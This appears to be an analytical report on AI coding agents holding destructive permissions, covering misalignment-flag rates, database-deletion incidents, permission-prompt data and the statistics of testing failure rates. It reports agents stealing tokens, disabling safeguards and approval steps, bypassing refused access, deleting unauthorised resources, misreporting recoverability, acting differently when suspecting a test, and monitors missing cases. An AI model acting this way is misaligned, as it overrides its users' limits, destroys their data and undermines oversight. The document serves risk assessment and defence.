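OpenAI also estimated how often Astra would misbehave in normal work, which is closer to the q a deployer needs. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses, so neither agent could touch a real system. An automated monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user intended.

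Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks (0.063%), and Sol received 73, about one per 740 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Because the counts are small, Astra's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the models.

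A flag at severity 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Deleting cloud data without approval would qualify, but so would switching off a monitoring system or uploading private code to an unapproved service. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases, and none is a deletion:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.
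- It altered a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code, and then tried to release the code.
- After the normal route refused it access, it tried to add test users by connecting directly to the underlying database.
- It set up an hourly automated helper with every available permission and turned off the step that required approval for each action.

Using 0.063% as the rate at which Astra destroys data would therefore be a mistake. The total of 34 flags doesn't show how many were erasures, which matters more to this deployer. In the worked example, the break-even rate is one erasure in 10,000 tasks, or about five in 54,218. If six of Astra's flags had been erasures of $200,000 databases, an agent with that record would lose money. If none had been, the upper confidence bound on the erasure rate would be about 0.006%, and the agent would probably be worth using under those conditions.

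Most kinds of flag were less common for Astra than for Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common. This matters to anyone who leaves credentials where an agent can find them, because the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had found its access token in an unrelated file.

The rates are best treated as approximate. Each attempt covered only one turn, so an agent that works through ten similar turns would have roughly ten times the chance of a flag. OpenAI staff may also give their agents different work and permissions than other deployers do. OpenAI recommends using the results as a signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

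The monitor can also miss severe cases. An earlier version caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3. But when OpenAI imitated a new kind of misbehaviour by removing a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases in that category as severe. Astra may also be harder to monitor than Sol, because the monitor relied on written reasoning and Astra's is less likely to reveal misconduct. This could explain some of the fall from 73 flags to 34. Deletions are probably the least affected, since OpenAI found that highly destructive actions were usually recognisable without the reasoning.

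Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

These rates cannot safely be compared with older ones, because OpenAI has changed its severity levels since the GPT-5.5 card and does not consider them directly comparable. That card reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which would make Sol look more than ten times worse. OpenAI's like-for-like simulation did find that Sol took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, so the deterioration was real, though its size is unclear. Astra's figures date from September 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 and published the *GPT-6.2 System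 Card* (2026) on 17 November, so the September rates may not apply to the newer version.

### Failures that come in clusters

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that attempts fail independently. This is often untrue of agents, because a company can run hundreds of copies of the same model with the same instructions and credentials. Whatever makes one copy fail may make the others fail too.

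A single sentence in the instructions can be a shared cause of failures across agents. The Astra card reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises that seemed to allow internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Still, the difference is thirtyfold, and a company that copied the vaguer instructions to every agent would raise the failure rate of all of them at once. OpenAI also found that Sol's tendency to overstep could increase when its standing instructions stressed persistence.

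One wrong assumption can also cause several losses within a single task. In another case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

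We can see how clustering changes the formulas by supposing that the deployer runs the same 10,000 tasks in 100 batches. In each batch, 100 copies of the agent work at once, each on a different customer's database. The failure rate is still 0.05%, but now a shared fault affects one batch in 2,000, and every copy in that batch erases its database.

| | Independent failures | Whole batches fail together |
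|---|---|---|
| Expected number of erased databases | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of at least one erasure | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| Loss the first time a fault strikes | $200,000 | $20 million |

The expected loss doesn't change, because averages add up whether or not the failures are linked. But the formula for the chance of at least one failure now gives far too high a result, and anyone who plans for losses of $200,000 at a time will be unprepared for the larger losses that occur when failures happen together. About 95% of deployers in this position would complete all 10,000 tasks without a loss and would reasonably, but wrongly, think their agents are safe.

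Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the tasks were independent, 10,000 tasks without a failure would give an upper confidence bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If whole batches succeed or fail together, the deployer has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%.

The example is extreme, because real faults will rarely hit every copy in a batch and no others. Clustering can even reduce the damage if the agents share one database, because they can erase it only once. The danger is greatest when many copies can access separate valuable assets, such as when a software supplier runs the same agent for each of its customers.

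Clusters of failures are harder to interrupt when they happen quickly. A deployer can limit the loss to one database by stopping all the agents after the first erasure, but only if somebody notices before the others act. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated monitoring meant to let people intervene before an incident grows. This could work well against an agent that misbehaves over several hours. It would help less against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, unless the software could block the command without waiting for a person.

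### Human workers also destroy data

The worked example leaves out the risk that the employee whose time the agent saves might also erase a database. In 2017, for example, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the live database, thinking it was the standby copy, and the company permanently lost about six hours of its customers' changes.

A fair comparison uses the difference between the two failure rates. If a human erases the database at rate h, the agent's expected net benefit over N tasks is:

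N × (saving per task - (q - h) × L)

If using an agent saves $20 per task and erasing a database costs $200,000, an agent that erases one database in 2,000 tasks is the better choice when the human would erase more than one in 2,500. If the human would also erase one in 2,000, the agent saves $200,000 over 10,000 tasks. A deployer who rejects an agent because its failure rate isn't zero, without measuring the human's failure rate, may therefore be keeping the more dangerous option.

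The human rate, h, is hard to find. Companies investigate when somebody deletes a database, but they seldom count the thousands of uneventful tasks needed to calculate a rate. General figures for human error are a poor substitute, because most errors destroy nothing and people often catch their own before they take effect. The human rate also has to come from the same kind of work as the agent's, with the same permissions. A senior engineer who rarely touches the live database and a junior one who works on it every day could have very different rates.

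Even if agents and employees made destructive mistakes at the same rate, the pattern of losses could differ. A company's employees may all follow the same bad manual, but they usually work more slowly than agents and notice different things, so one of them is more likely to stop after a colleague's mistake. Agents have the advantage that a developer can correct a fault once and send the correction to every copy, as OpenAI tried to do with overwritten files. This helps deployers whose agents have not yet triggered the fault.

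## How agents come to hold destructive permissions in practice

Demonstrations may be a main reason why deployers give agents destructive permissions, such as permission to delete a database, but the available evidence is too thin to settle the question. If they were, people should widen an agent's access soon after they see it succeed, and reports of destructive incidents should often mention an earlier success that persuaded somebody to grant the access. The evidence does not fit either prediction very well.

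### Approvals over hundreds of sessions

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

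Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic suggests this is because new users check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in this way can be a good way to supervise a long programming task, but it gives little protection against a single fast command, because the user can interrupt only after the damage is done.

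One success does not easily explain an increase spread over hundreds of sessions. If one good result were enough, most users who ever turn off the prompts would do so in their first few sessions, and the share of sessions run without prompts would then level off. The initial 20% could reflect early demonstrations, but some of those users may already have disliked prompts.

However, an average can rise smoothly even when each person changes abruptly. Suppose every user approves each action by hand until the agent does something impressive, then turns off the approval prompts that day. If this happens in the fifth session for some users, the five-hundredth for others, and at many points in between, the average will still rise gradually. Individual histories would show what happened just before each user switched, but Anthropic has not published them.

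The most experienced users are unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Some people whose agent broke something early may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting users in the figures for experienced users.

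In the same study, Anthropic also found that the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the growth was smooth across model releases. A new model usually arrives with launch videos and enthusiastic first reports, so if these persuaded people to give agents more freedom, autonomy should have jumped at each release. The pattern looks more like the result of growing familiarity than a response to new demonstrations, although the measure covers only about one turn in a thousand, and a long turn is not the same as permission to delete things.

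Familiarity with an agent can also mislead. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a destructive failure give an upper confidence bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate, which is far better evidence than one success. But if a person approved each action, that bound applies to the agent and the person together, and only to the kind of work the agent was given at the time. The gradual growth of permissions is therefore stronger evidence against the influence of a single success than against the influence of a long run of easy ones, such as the weeks Yue spent with her toy inbox.

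### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a particular action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most of the requests were probably for routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the 97% approval rate isn't alarming on its own. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97 of them. An experiment Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence of inattention, since most of the 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command. The figure for plans shows that people object to some of what an agent proposes, though someone who rejects a plan may only want the work done differently.

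According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

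Many of these rules allow much more than they seem to. About 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts a general programming tool such as Python or Node. A programmer who writes such a rule probably wants to avoid approving each test script, but a Python program can also delete any file the programmer can delete. It thus gives the agent destructive access to any of those files that have no other copy, even though deletion appears nowhere in the rule.

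The "don't ask again" button is the most direct way for a single event to become a standing permission. With one click, the user approves both the command on screen and later commands of that kind. Because the click comes before the command runs, the user may grant the permission without ever having seen the agent carry out such a command successfully.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how casually people approve actions. The counts themselves need little interpretation, but they don't show why people changed their settings. Someone who trusts the agent and someone who is tired of clicking would end up with the same rule in the settings file.

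### What the deployers had seen before the damage

Incident reports can be more specific about motives, at least when the deployer has written about the decision.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune, drawing largely on his social media posts, reported that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it manually.

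Lemkin's access to the live database seems to have come with the platform. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Before that change, someone who let the agent build an application could also be letting it alter live data, without making a separate decision to do so. The freeze, whatever form it took, did not remove the agent's ability to delete data.

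Masad's statement is strong evidence that the deletion happened, but the claim that the agent gave false advice about recovery rests on Lemkin's account. Fortune does not describe any success that had persuaded Lemkin to trust the agent with live data. Looking back, Lemkin regretted believing the agent's report that the data was gone, and he thought the deletion would have happened anyway.

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, more clearly admitted misplaced trust. In March 2026, he described how his course platform lost its production database. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) recounts that he was building a new website on infrastructure it shared with the course platform, using Claude Code to operate Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. The agent created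 duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the database.

Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands". He had knowingly let it plan changes, apply them and destroy infrastructure, which removed the last point at which he would have checked. It is less clear why he relied on the agent, since Chandler mentions no particular earlier success. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He then added extra backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, none of which involved changing the agent.

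At PocketOS, which lost its database and backups in April 2026, by contrast, nobody deliberately gave the agent the access it used. The company was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI code editor. The agent found a token, and Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token's permissions. Sarah Bedell of Railway told Chandler that the customer's agent had a token with full permissions, while Crane complained that Railway's tokens carried blanket permissions across all environments.

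These accounts are compatible, since Crane issued the token and Railway's design determined what it could do. Earlier good results may well explain why PocketOS was using a coding agent in its rehearsal environment, though neither side discusses any. But such results can't explain why the agent was able to delete the live database, because Crane didn't know the token allowed that. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the rehearsal environment. This is weak evidence of why it ran the command, since a model can produce a plausible explanation even when it is inaccurate.

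Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, but Railway did restore it, apparently in full.

An incident in September 2026 comes closer to a run of early successes followed by a disaster. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had given the agent eleven repair tasks on software for analysing historical stock-option data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went without trouble. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, known as the mirror.

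*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that wrote its own script to clear out an old mirror because the existing script could not update it in place. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and erased what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files from the old mirror.

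Ten successes in a row give an upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate, but only for similar tasks, and clearing a folder full of junctions was a different task. The published accounts don't mention the developer widening the agent's access after the tenth success, or specify the approval setting. The agent may have had access to the live files from the beginning because they were on the same computer. If so, the successes did not lead to that access, although they could have made the developer check the eleventh task less carefully.

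The deletions also damaged the project's local history in Git, a system that stores past versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. These details all come from the developer, however. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the Reddit post is no longer online, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how much was lost.

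The last incident may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November, because the finished edit of the whole season had disappeared. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet, which first reported the story, that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed that same day.

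TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed the "human factor" and "not AI", as quoted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). She denied that an agent had acted independently, but as Landymore observes, a person may still have been using an AI tool. Priestley (2026) took TV4's denial at face value in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

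Nobody disputes that the production company lost its edit of the season, but the cause is disputed. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed, so the company has to re-edit the season from scratch. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports a delay until 2027. Nobody willing to be named has described an agent's access to the server, who granted it, or how well the agent had worked before, so the case can't be used as evidence for or against the influence of demonstrations.

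### Sorting the causes

| Case | How the agent was able to do the damage | Earlier success on record | Evidence that success led to the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | She connected it to her real mailbox | Weeks on a toy inbox | Her own statement |
| Replit and SaaStr | The platform did not keep development away from live data | None described | None |
| DataTalks.Club | The deployer let it run Terraform, including deletions | None described | Indirect: he admitted over-relying on it |
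| PocketOS | It found a token with more authority than the owner intended | None described | None |
| 48,218 files | Probably through ordinary access to the developer's computer | Ten tasks | None, though the successes may have reduced caution |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Disputed, and possibly no agent was involved | None described | None |

Only Yue explicitly connected earlier good results with her decision to widen an agent's access. But the six incidents are a very poor sample, because deployers who granted the same access after one good result and lost nothing have no reason to write about it. Journalists also have more reason to ask what an agent deleted than what it had done well earlier, so the lack of an earlier success in a news story doesn't show that there wasn't one.

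Finding an earlier success wouldn't prove much either. People usually abandon an agent that fails at everything, so almost anyone who has used one long enough to suffer a disaster will have seen it succeed, whether or not that success persuaded them. Only Yue's statement establishes that the deployer changed the agent's permissions because of an earlier success.

### Convenience, defaults and commercial pressure

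There is better evidence that developers switch off permission prompts for convenience than that they do so because of demonstrations. Anthropic estimates that developers answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. At 100 prompts a day and ten seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes a day, or roughly 70 hours over a working year. A developer who expects a careless deletion about once a year, and expects to lose a day's work to it, would save time overall by turning the prompts off, even if the agent has never done anything impressive. Turning them off is a bad choice if the agent can reach the only copy of something valuable.

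Anthropic says that Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted the automated check because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Supervision also becomes less practical as jobs get longer, since a job may need hundreds of steps and few people want to approve each one. In Anthropic's February data on other companies' agents, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones.

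Convenience and trust can both contribute to the same decision, however. People want the prompts to stop because they are annoying, but most would put up with them if they expected the agent to wreck their files. A few early successes could reassure them enough to turn the prompts off. In that case, convenience would be the motive but the demonstrations would also be necessary, and removing either might prevent the user from granting the permission.

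The rules suggest that trust isn't very specific, since 43% of users had rules that allow any program in a general-purpose language. People who were relying on what they had seen the agent do well might have allowed only those commands and kept the prompts for others. Users with these broad rules either trusted the agent with nearly everything or did not realise how much the rules covered. The second seems likely for many of them, because writing one broad rule is easier than working out a safe list.

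Default settings can remove the user's decision. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default during its February study, so some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect users learning how to set up the product as they preferred. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, a classifier model blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A new user's agent can therefore act without asking because Anthropic chose that default, based on far more testing than any user's first impressions could draw on.

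An administrator can make the same choice for a whole company. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. If an administrator bases such a choice on a few good results, one person's error of judgement affects every employee, including those who have never seen the agent work. Anthropic doesn't describe how Garner Health reached its decision.

Agents can also get destructive permissions through credentials, without anyone deciding to trust them. Anthropic reports that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. A user who wants to get on with the job may hand over the nearest token, even if it allows much more than the job requires. An agent that can create permissions can also choose one that is too broad. When somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information,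 it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but if it had succeeded, the excessive permission would have come from the agent's choice, with no demonstration involved.

Commercial pressure has the weakest direct evidence, although the motive is obvious. Fortune (2026) reports engineers' complaints that companies now give work once done by senior engineers to junior or less technical staff who use AI. One engineer described generated code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the production database. These are individual accounts, and they are more about who does the work than what permissions agents get. Such pressure could still matter, because less experienced staff are less likely to know which credentials are dangerous or to have the standing to insist on a delay.

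Of these explanations, badly scoped credentials best fit the PocketOS case, and a platform default best fits the Replit case. Convenience is the most plausible reason for the many broad rules in Claude Code. Demonstrations may make people comfortable enough to choose the convenient option, but the usage data can't separate their influence from the other causes.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic draws almost the opposite lesson from its February study, which is that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them in practice. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes.

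Results from Anthropic's staff support the argument. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On this view, excessive caution is the worse mistake, because people spend hours approving harmless actions and doing work by hand that an agent could do as well or better. This loss is spread over millions of uneventful sessions that never make the news, so an account that focuses on a handful of deleted databases would miss it.

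The wider data are also reassuring. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (individual actions by agents) from customers who had built their own software on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That share might be higher if deployers routinely granted destructive access after one good demonstration.

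The argument is convincing about how long agents could work, but much less convincing about what they should be able to destroy. A 50% success rate on five-hour tasks is impressive when someone can discard the failures, but it would be terrible for an agent with access to the only copy of a database. Anthropic cautions that the two durations aren't directly comparable, since METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs.

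A deployer could also easily limit an agent's running time too strictly and its access too loosely, by stopping it too often while leaving a dangerous token where it can find it. An agent that works for 45 minutes on a copied folder may do no lasting harm, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The same company could then have both the overhang and excessive permissions, so evidence of one would not be evidence against the other.

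The 0.8% is a share of actions, about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so many of these actions would have destroyed nothing. But an agent may have a permission for months before using it, so the share of actions is a poor measure of how many agents could delete something important. The sample also over-represents jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, which could make irreversible actions look rarer than they are across deployments.

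Claude based these classifications on each action's context, which often doesn't show whether a backup exists or whether the action took place in a test. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have promoted a similar idea, that models can already do more than people ask of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all benefit when customers give agents more work. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong, and the estimate of what Claude could do came from METR, not from any of these companies.

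### Teams that keep agents on a short leash

Independent research supports Anthropic's claim that many deployers are cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Among the systems whose builders reported how many steps the agent took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five.

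The teams also restricted what agents could access and change. One agent that investigated technical faults could only read the production system and write reports for engineers. Some agents with write access made their changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy, where software checked the results before they reached the live system. Another agent had the same permissions as the employee using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the agent's steps in advance, and the only team that allowed open-ended exploration confined it to a sandbox.

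These builders had presumably seen their agents succeed many times. Yet Pan and colleagues found that deployed agents took fewer steps without a person than research prototypes did, which they interpret as autonomy narrowing when an agent goes into real use. We would expect the opposite if success in a trial usually led straight to wider permissions. The finding also shows that a deployer can be impressed enough with an agent to deploy it and still refuse to give it much power.

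These teams are probably more careful than deployers in general. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and set out to study successful deployments. A company that had given an agent unrestricted permissions and lost its database would be less likely to appear in such a sample or agree to an interview. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so the limits may now be looser.

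The teams didn't usually base their caution on measured failure rates. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known correct answers and relied on methods such as user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. Tight limits are sensible when a team doesn't know how often its agent fails. But if these teams came under pressure to loosen the limits, they might have little evidence beyond a series of good impressions. That pressure could come from the desire for higher productivity, which 80% of respondents gave as a reason for building agents, while 12% cited reducing risk.

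The contrast with Claude Code may come from who decides. An individual programmer can turn off the prompts in seconds and gets all the benefit of fewer interruptions. A company that serves customers may need several people to agree, and the person who wants the agent to work faster is often not the one responsible for the database. If so, a persuasive demonstration should matter most where one person can watch it and grant access, as Yue did with her own mailbox.

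### The missing experiment

No study appears to directly measure what permissions people grant an agent after a single demonstration. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds more broadly that most work on human oversight of AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or only discusses concepts and frameworks. The experiments on trust show how people change their expectations of an AI system, and Anthropic's data show what settings people use, but nobody seems to have connected the two.

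A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of a demonstration from the effect of annoyance at permission prompts. Researchers could randomly assign deployers to see no demonstration, one success, ten successes or a measured failure rate, and then have them set up the agent's access to a realistic system. Half of each group could face frequent prompts and the other half very few. Participants would need to choose actual credentials and settings, because someone who says they trust an agent may still refuse to let it delete anything.

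A company with detailed usage records could compare the sessions before each user turned off approval prompts with similar sessions after which the user left them on. If users tended to turn them off just after an unusually good result, that would strengthen the case that demonstrations influence the decision, whereas a tendency to do so after a day with unusually many prompts would suggest that convenience matters more.

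## How much testing destructive access requires

Some deployers grant destructive access because a demonstration impressed them, and others grant it through a default setting or a badly scoped token. Any of them could first calculate how much testing would justify the permission. They would choose the highest failure rate they can tolerate, then work out how many test attempts they need to show that the agent fails less often than that.

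### The tolerable failure rate

An agent is worth using only if it saves more per task than it loses per task on average. The average loss is the failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure, so the highest tolerable failure rate is:

benefit per task / loss per failure

An agent that saves $20 per task and could erase a $200,000 database breaks even if it erases the database once in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.01%. A deployer who wants to keep half of the savings needs a rate no higher than 0.005%. A small firm that one erasure would bankrupt needs an even lower rate. If the employee who does the work now also occasionally erases a database, the deployer can add the employee's failure rate to the limit.

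If the same agent can also send mistaken payments, the combined average loss from erasures and payments has to stay below $20 per task. A deployer who allowed $10 for each would halve the tolerable rate of erasures.

### The number of attempts

If the agent completes every test attempt without a failure, the upper confidence bound comes down to the tolerable rate q after this many attempts:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - q)

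This is roughly three divided by q. A deployer who is willing to accept one failure during the test needs more attempts. There must be enough that an agent with a failure rate of exactly q would have no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 - q)^n + n × q × (1 - q)^(n - 1) = 0.05

| Tolerable failure rate | Attempts with no failures | Attempts with one failure | Attempts with two failures |
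|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Allowing one failure increases the number of attempts required by about 58%, and allowing two more than doubles it. Before starting, the deployer has to choose how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 299 attempts, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a 1% failure rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

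Good agents will often fail these tests. If an agent's true failure rate is half the tolerable rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing the test that allows no failures, and a 31% chance of passing the longer test that allows one. To have a 90% chance of passing the test of 29,956 attempts, an agent would need to erase a database no more than about once in 284,000 tasks. An agent that fails may therefore be safe enough to use, but the deployer hasn't shown that it is.

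### Conditions for a valid test

The numbers in the table assume that attempts are independent. Faults that affect many copies of an agent at once break this assumption, and more testing doesn't necessarily remove doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic as failure-free tests accumulate. A very long run without failures could mean that the software is reliable, or that the test keeps repeating the same easy case. An assessor who seriously doubts that the tests are independent therefore becomes more confident in the software at first, then less confident as the run continues.

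The test also has to match real use, especially in the amount of data, the permissions and the faults in the agent's tools. Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, and a test with working credentials and no stray tokens would have missed the failure at PocketOS. A realistic test environment holds as much data as the real one and has a harmless substitute for every credential the agent could find.

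*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varies both the instructions and the tools. It rewrites each request with synonyms, irrelevant details or corrections halfway through, then checks whether the agent still reaches the same correct final state. It also makes tools time out, reject calls that come too quickly, or return incomplete, outdated or differently formatted data. Incomplete and outdated data seem particularly relevant to destructive access, since an agent using an old list of backups might delete the only good one.

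In Gupta's tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the more heavily altered wording. The model is now old, so the method is more useful than the scores. The tests covered only 20 tasks, with two runs for each combination of conditions. Gupta reports that rate limits reduced success more than any other fault, but that ranking is based on few failures: five in 80 attempts with rate limits, compared with one in 80 with timeouts. Gupta suggests that testing for rare failures may take 10,000 or more attempts.

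The model, its instructions and its tools must also stay the same throughout testing. If a deployer rewrites the instructions after a failure, the earlier attempts tested a different agent. The software around the model also affects results, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

Finally, the records have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. A coarse log might record that the monitor failed, but not whether it intervened unnecessarily or missed a needed intervention. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An agent's log likewise needs to distinguish an unnecessary request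 for approval from an unapproved deletion.

### More attempts or more tasks

A deployer could reach 29,956 attempts by running 20 tasks about 1,500 times each. This would give a very good measure of how the agent performs on those 20 tasks, but it would be weak evidence of how the agent performs on any others.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these sources of uncertainty. They arrange test results in three levels: scenarios (such as a retailer's or a bank's systems), tasks within each scenario, and repeated attempts at each task. Suppose a deployer draws M tasks at random from the real work and runs each one N times. If p is the agent's success rate on a given task, the variance of its average score (a measure of how far the score could be off by chance) is:

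(variance of p between tasks + average of p × (1 - p) / N) / M

Raising N shrinks only the second term, which reflects chance in individual attempts. The first term arises because some tasks are harder for the agent than others and the deployer has sampled only some of the tasks. It shrinks only when M increases. So for a fixed total number of attempts, using a new task each time gives the most precise estimate of the overall success rate.

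In a simulated example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points. Someone who made that mistake would report a margin of error of about 5 points when the correct margin was about 14.

The same mistake is much worse when failures are rare. Suppose each task either always leads to an erasure or never does. If 20 randomly chosen tasks produce no erasures, up to 14% of all tasks could still lead to one. Running each of the 20 tasks 1,500 times instead of once doesn't lower that bound.

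Repeated attempts are still useful for finding tasks an agent performs inconsistently, and for testing an agent that will do the same few jobs every day. But drawing tasks at random is essential because, as Milletarì and Kundu warn, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

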